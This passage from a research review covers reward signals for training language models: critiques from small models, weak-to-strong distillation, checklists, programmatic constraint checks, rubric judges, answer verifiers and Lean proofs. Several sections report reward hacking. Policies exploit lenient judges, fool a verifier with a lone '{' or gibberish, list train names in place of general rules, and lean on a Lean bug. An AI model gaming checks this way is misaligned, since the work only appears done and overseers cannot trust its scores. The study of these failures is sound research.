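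Small models can also critique a larger one while it works. In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) had a model comment every five or ten steps on coding agents that were fixing problems in real software. Before it was trained to write critiques, a model with 4 billion parameters changed the share of problems solved by −3.6 to +8.2 percentage points across six agents. After training, it raised the share by 5.6 to 14.4 points. The GPT-OSS-120B agent, for example, solved 20.4% of problems without critiques, 16.8% with critiques from the model before training and 34.8% with critiques from the model after training.

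The small model was trained on data from Claude Opus 4.6, so it was passing on some of a strong model's knowledge. When Opus wrote the critiques, two of the agents gained about 18 points, roughly three times their gain with the small model. Critique quality therefore mattered far more here than in Yang and colleagues' shorter tasks. Gandhi and colleagues also found that the small model did slightly better when it learned to give only general guidance. Opus did much better with detailed advice, partly because the agents copied its code.

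Preparing the critique writer may be especially important when the policy is already likely to be right. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) found that a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, without further training, could not reliably tell whether its answers were right and often changed right answers to wrong ones. Training it on a stronger model's critiques helped more than training it on its own critiques.

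### Weak critiques and weak labels

Training a stronger model to imitate a weaker one can lower its performance, as happened with Feng and colleagues' student. Weak critiques avoid one cause of this harm, because the stronger model is trained to match its own behaviour when it can see the critique, whereas a wrong label trains it to reproduce the error. In the tests without training, Phi-4 scored 83.3% on GPQA Diamond with 16 tries when given the worst critiques, only half a point below its score without critiques. A model that can ignore bad critiques may lose little from them, although the "worst" set was probably not uniformly bad.

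But weak models can also help without writing critiques. Feng and colleagues compare a weak teacher after reinforcement learning with the same teacher before it, and use the change in its log-probabilities as the student's reward for each token:

$$r_t(v) = \log \pi_{\text{after}}(v \mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\text{before}}(v \mid s_t)$$

Suppose reinforcement learning raised the weak teacher's probability of opening with "2" from 20% to 40%, and the stronger student already gives it 80%. Training the student to imitate the teacher would pull the student down toward 40%. Rewarding the student for the change in the teacher's probability would still encourage "2", because the reward is the log of the ratio between the new and old probabilities, log(40/20), or about +0.69. With this second method, Qwen3-4B rose from 72.5% to 77.6% on AIME 2024, although its teacher scored 51.3%. The teacher had learned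 from verifiable rewards, so the method also depends on accurate supervision at an earlier stage.

*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) similarly takes the difference between a better and a worse weak model and applies it to the student's own base model. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* uses the weak teacher's change only to amplify updates that a verifier supports. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025) does train students on a weaker model's full solutions, including wrong ones, but those students have not yet learned to reason at length. They may have more to learn from a weak model's examples than Feng and colleagues' students did.

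These results come from different policies, tasks and sources of supervision, so they don't show whether critiques or labels are the better training signal. Jin and colleagues did not train their policies on the weak models' answers, or on correct answers to set a ceiling. Without both runs, we can't calculate the share of the performance gap recovered, the measure that Burns and colleagues introduced for weak labels.

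## Checkable constraints compared with exact chains of steps

Jin and colleagues' runs on instructions and science questions differed in too many ways to isolate the effect of the task. In a worked example, we can hold everything else fixed. Suppose two tasks have five parts each, and a policy gets each part right 70% of the time, independently of the others.

The first task is a thank-you letter that must begin with "Dear", name the gift, stay under 100 words, contain no commas and end with a postscript. The second is a calculation that starts with 4, doubles it, adds 3, squares the result, subtracts 1 and divides by 5. The correct values are 8, 11, 121, 120 and 24. The policy completes either task perfectly with probability 0.7⁵, or 17%.

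If the policy adds 8 and 3 to get 12 and does everything else right, it ends with 28.6. This wrong answer doesn't show which step failed, because a policy that added correctly and then squared 11 to get 144 would also reach 28.6. For the letter, however, a program can report exactly which requirement failed.

### What partial scores and repairs add

A program can score the letter by the fraction of requirements it meets, while an answer check scores the calculation 1 or 0. A group of rollouts with equal scores gives GRPO no training signal. With eight rollouts per group, 23% of the calculation groups contain no success and so give no signal, while only about one letter group in 2,700 has eight equal scores.

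The table compares three rewards in a simple model where each part has its own logit and the baseline is the average reward. It shows the number of rollouts needed with each reward to estimate the gradient equally precisely, relative to a signal that scores each part separately and applies each score only to its own part.

| Reward | 5 parts | 10 parts | 20 parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate score for each part | 1 | 1 | 1 |
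| Fraction of parts right | 6 | 13 | 26 |
| All or nothing | 7 | 46 | about 1,600 |

With five parts, rewarding the fraction of parts that pass is hardly better than the all-or-nothing reward, because GRPO still assigns one number to the whole rollout. Most of the possible gain comes from knowing which part failed. Partial credit becomes far more valuable as the number of parts grows.

The letter can also be easier to repair than the calculation. Suppose the policy may revise once, again with 70% accuracy on each part it redoes. In the letter, it can redo only the parts that failed, which raises the chance of meeting every requirement from 17% to 62%. In the calculation, an early error spoils every later value. If the checker locates the first error, the policy can keep the steps before it and redo the rest, which raises the chance of a correct answer to 42%. If the checker reports only that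 the answer is wrong, the policy has to start again, which gives 31%. The letter would also end at 31% if its checker reported only pass or fail. Its advantage therefore depends on the number of parts, what the checker reports, and what the policy can fix separately.

Real constraints are less independent than these. FollowBench adds constraints to an instruction one at a time and measures both the share of constraints met and the share of responses that meet them all. According to *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct met 79.0% of the constraints at the fifth level and all of them in 54.4% of responses. If failures were independent, only 31% of responses would have met every constraint, so the failures must be concentrated in some of the responses.

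### Training on checklists

The same paper describes a way to train on separate judgements. For each of 130,000 instructions, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model reads several responses of varying quality and writes a weighted checklist of ways a response could fail. The model then scores two of the policy's responses on every item. If a program can test an item exactly, the method averages the program's result with the model's score. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then raises the probability of the response with the higher weighted total relative to the other.

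The table compares this method with two others that also choose between pairs of responses. The IFEval and FollowBench columns give the share of responses that meet every constraint, with strict grading for IFEval. The InFoBench column gives the share of requirements met.

| Source of the preferences | IFEval | FollowBench | InFoBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) | 72.5% | 71.4% | 78.1% |
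| Skywork reward model | 68.0% | 69.5% | 82.0% |
| The 72B judge without a checklist | 68.9% | 70.3% | 76.1% |
| The 72B judge and programs, with a checklist | 72.6% | 75.3% | 84.1% |

The third and fourth rows use the same judge, so the difference between them comes from the checklist and its programs. On IFEval, training improves the score over the untrained model by 2.3 points under looser grading but doesn't improve it under strict grading.

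The checklist scores were less accurate than the Skywork reward model's on a standard test of reward models. In the test's reasoning category, the checklist scores picked the better response 88.5% of the time, compared with 98.1% for Skywork. As in Razin and colleagues' experiments, the more accurate scores did not always train the better policy. The checklists also had gaps that the policy could exploit. In early experiments, the policy sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself, so the researchers added an item requiring a direct answer to every checklist.

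### Training on constraints that programs can test

*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) replaced the judge with short programs and trained with GRPO, adding up a separate reward for each constraint the response meets. Training raised the score of an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval, and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench, a new test with 58 kinds of constraint that the training did not include. Training on up to five or six constraints per instruction worked better than training on up to three, even though neither test combines more than three.

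These policies also had successes to learn from. *VerIF* (2025) reports that two models' pass@64 on IFEval was more than 20% higher than their pass@1, so sampling more responses often produced a correct one.

The training made the policy worse at parts of the task that no program checked. One prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize profit, and set requirements for length, highlighting and certain words. The trained policy repeated the required words in bold and ignored the mathematics. The Tülu model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general response quality, fell from 33.5% to 21.3%. Its accuracy on GSM8K fell slightly, from 84.3% to 83.2%, so better constraint following did not improve exact arithmetic. When Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward model's score for the whole response, the AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6%, but the IFBench score reached only 30%.

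### When a judge scores each criterion

Many criteria are separate but too vague for a program to check, such as whether a medical answer explains when to see a doctor. Developers list such criteria in a rubric and have a language model judge them. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared several judges with the majority verdict of three leading models.

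| Judge | Medicine: wrongly accepted | Medicine: wrongly rejected | Science: wrongly accepted | Science: wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

These percentages are shares of all verdicts, so the share of unmet criteria that pass is higher. If 70% of the science criteria were unmet, for example, GPT-4o-mini would accept 28% of the unmet ones.

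Mahmoud and colleagues then trained policies on the scores of two of these judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B. They measured the share of each judge's newly credited criteria that all three reference models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share grew from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, a sign that the judge made errors the policy could exploit. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

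In about a third of the cases where the judge wrongly gave credit, the criterion required two things and the response contained only one. A criterion such as "names the drug and gives its dose" is a small all-or-nothing task, and the judge gave full marks for half of it. Splitting such criteria would make each verdict easier. *RubricEval* (2026) also found that judges were more accurate when they assessed one criterion at a time instead of a whole checklist. The task can still be difficult. GPT-4o scored only 55.97% on that benchmark's hard subset, and Gupta and Joshi report that the best of 18 judges reached 84.81% on a measure where guessing gives 50%.

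Agreement with another model is also an imperfect standard. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared three language models with physicians on 50 medical judgements. The models scored 62.7%, 81.7% and 86.5%, and the physicians scored 87.3%. Fifty judgements are too few to tell whether the two better models differ from the physicians. Combining the three judges by taking their median gave lower accuracy than the best single judge on every set of tasks.

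A rubric can produce a poor reward even when the judge scores every criterion accurately. After training with the stronger medical judge, evaluators with the rubric preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts, but evaluators without it preferred the untrained one on 78.4%. The trained policy's answers were more complete but longer and less factually accurate. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, and listing what an answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar decline in the quality of medical consultations when the reward was a sum of rubric points, although its judges preferred the trained policy for dialogue and writing.

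### How well verifiers recognize right answers

An exact chain with a short final answer avoids these vague criteria, but a program may still fail to recognize a right answer. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three rule-based verifiers on solutions from one reasoning model, using GPT-4o's judgements as the reference. All three had a precision of at least 98%, so nearly every answer they accepted was right. The table gives their recall, or true-positive rate, which is the share of right answers they accepted.

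| Rule-based verifier | Mathematics, average of four datasets | Hardest mathematics dataset | General science |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Hugging Face | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

The rules missed right answers that were written differently from the key. One gave an angle as 45° instead of π/4, and similar problems arise with "3 hours" and "180 minutes". Answers vary more in general science, which here included physics and finance. The low recall therefore comes from how people write the answers, not from how many steps the reasoning takes.

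A language model can recheck the answers that the rules reject. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with rules alone and with two hybrids that add this recheck. One hybrid used general-verifier, a published model, and the other used a 1.5-billion-parameter model that they fine-tuned to judge answers. The first two score columns show average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks after training on two different datasets, and the last shows accuracy on GPQA Diamond after training on general science. All scores for trained policies come from the best checkpoints.

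| Verifier used in training | Mathematics (DeepScaleR) | Mathematics (Skywork-OR1) | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 41.0% | 41.0% | 36.4% |
| Hugging Face rules | 55.0% | 58.7% | 41.4% |
| Rules, then general-verifier | 57.0% | 60.6% | 45.0% |
| Rules, then the fine-tuned model | 55.6% | 55.5% | 35.9% |

Rechecking with general-verifier added about 2 points in mathematics and 3.6 in science, where the rules had missed more right answers. The science gain is uncertain because GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so a score based on one answer per question would have a standard error of about 3.5 points. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) also found that a strong model-based verifier mattered most when the answers were hard to verify.

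The fine-tuned verifier was more accurate than the model it came from, but the policy learned to fool it with a single "{" or a long string of gibberish. The verifier's rewards diverged from GPT-4o's judgements after about 450 training steps on DeepScaleR and about 200 in science. Another verifier, xVerify, returned a verdict without writing out its reasoning. The policy did not learn to fool it, and xVerify's rewards stayed within 0.004 of the reference throughout training.

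Low recall doesn't explain why Jin and colleagues' science run was so uneven, because a program can easily match multiple-choice answers.

### Puzzles with separate checks and linked answers

Some tasks, such as puzzles about truthful knights and lying knaves, combine the separate checks of the letter with the linked parts of the calculation. Suppose A says "B is a knave", B says "C is a knave" and C says "A and B are both knaves". The only solution is that B is a knight and A and C are knaves.

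A program can check a proposed solution one statement at a time without solving the puzzle. But if a policy answers that A and C are knights and B is a knave, only C's statement fails and the other two pass, even though all three labels are wrong. Changing C to a knave fixes C's statement but makes B's fail. Then changing B to a knight makes A's fail, and the puzzle is solved only when A is changed too. The fraction of checks passed would therefore be a misleading reward here, and a critique that named only the failing statement would be of limited help.

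Checks on the final answer can also reward faulty reasoning. Suppose the five-step calculation ended in a yes-or-no question, and an error anywhere made either answer equally likely. The policy would still complete the chain correctly 17% of the time, but it would reach the right answer by luck another 42% of the time. About 71% of the rewarded rollouts would then contain an error. With four equally likely options, the share would be 55%. Accidental matches are much rarer when the answer can be any number. Rahman, Shen and colleagues measured how often the written steps supported a correct answer and found that this also depended on the model.

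### Satisfying the checker without finding the rule

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies a task in which the separate checks did not capture the purpose of the exercise. A model reads descriptions of trains labelled eastbound or westbound and has to write a logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The checker applies the rule to the trains and compares the results with the labels.

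A model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name, which labels every train correctly without giving a general rule. Some models wrote such a list in the form of a rule by naming the particular cars that eastbound trains carried. To detect this, the researchers renamed all the trains and cars and tested the same output again. Renaming breaks a list of names but doesn't affect a rule about colour.

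The table shows how many of the 250 hardest problems each model solved with a real rule and on how many it passed the original check with a shortcut.

| Model | Real rules | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 |
| GPT-5 Mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 59 |
| GPT-5 Mini, low reasoning effort | 8% | 0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 3% | 184 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 |

No model without RLVR used a shortcut, although the researchers had to assume how OpenAI trained its models. RLVR did not always lead to shortcuts. OLMo-3 32B used none, while OLMo-3.1, which was trained with more reinforcement learning, used 13 across all difficulty levels.

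Helff and colleagues found stronger evidence of the cause by training two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on the same tasks, one with the original checker and one with the renaming check. With the original checker, the two scores separated after about 250 steps, and the gap reached 3.5 points out of 10 by step 500. With the renaming check, the gap stayed near zero. The renaming check still used only the finished output, but it worked because it tested whether the rule generalized, which was the purpose of the task.

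### Formal proofs and their statements

Formal proof makes every step of an exact chain checkable. The policy writes its proof in Lean, the language JURY-RL used to verify majority answers. Lean's kernel, a small trusted program, accepts the proof only if each step is valid. When a step fails, Lean shows where. A faulty derivation therefore fails even if its conclusion is correct, unless the software around the kernel has a bug.

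The kernel can't check whether the formal statement matches the problem someone meant to pose. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes how small differences in Lean can change a statement's meaning. For instance, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. The ordinary identity a − b + b = a is then false for a = 2 and b = 3, so no prover can prove it. Other mistakes make a problem too easy. One translation contained a condition that nothing could satisfy, so any conclusion could be proved from it.

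Programs used to audit five benchmarks and their variants, about 10,000 problems in total, flagged 4,833 possible faults. Lean itself confirmed 398 of these, for example by proving that a statement was false. The counts include several versions of the same benchmark, so they aren't error rates. The faults could raise or lower a prover's reported score.

The surrounding software has also let invalid proofs through. A bug in older versions of Lean allowed one command to report success without the usual kernel check. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug. They expect reinforcement learning to find any such loophole that raises the reward.

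A formal verifier can accept a valid proof about the wrong problem. *Algebraic World Model* (2026), which proves statements about games, tested Lean-based verification with deliberately planted errors. The verification rejected all 12 invalid proofs, but it detected none of the errors planted in the model of the game's rules and accepted theorems about the wrong goal.

Language models can compare a formal statement with the original problem, but they make mistakes too. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a statement about the zeros of a function that passed such a comparison even though its assumptions contradicted each other. The researchers now replace the conclusion of each theorem with an arbitrary one and run the proof again. If the proof still succeeds, it never depended on the conclusion, and the assumptions are probably contradictory.

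Translation errors also affect training rewards. Gupta and Joshi report that when a program translated answers into Lean before trying to prove them, 84.5% of the answers it approved were correct. Huang and colleagues' rule-based verifiers only compared final answers with a key, and at least 98% of the answers they accepted were correct.
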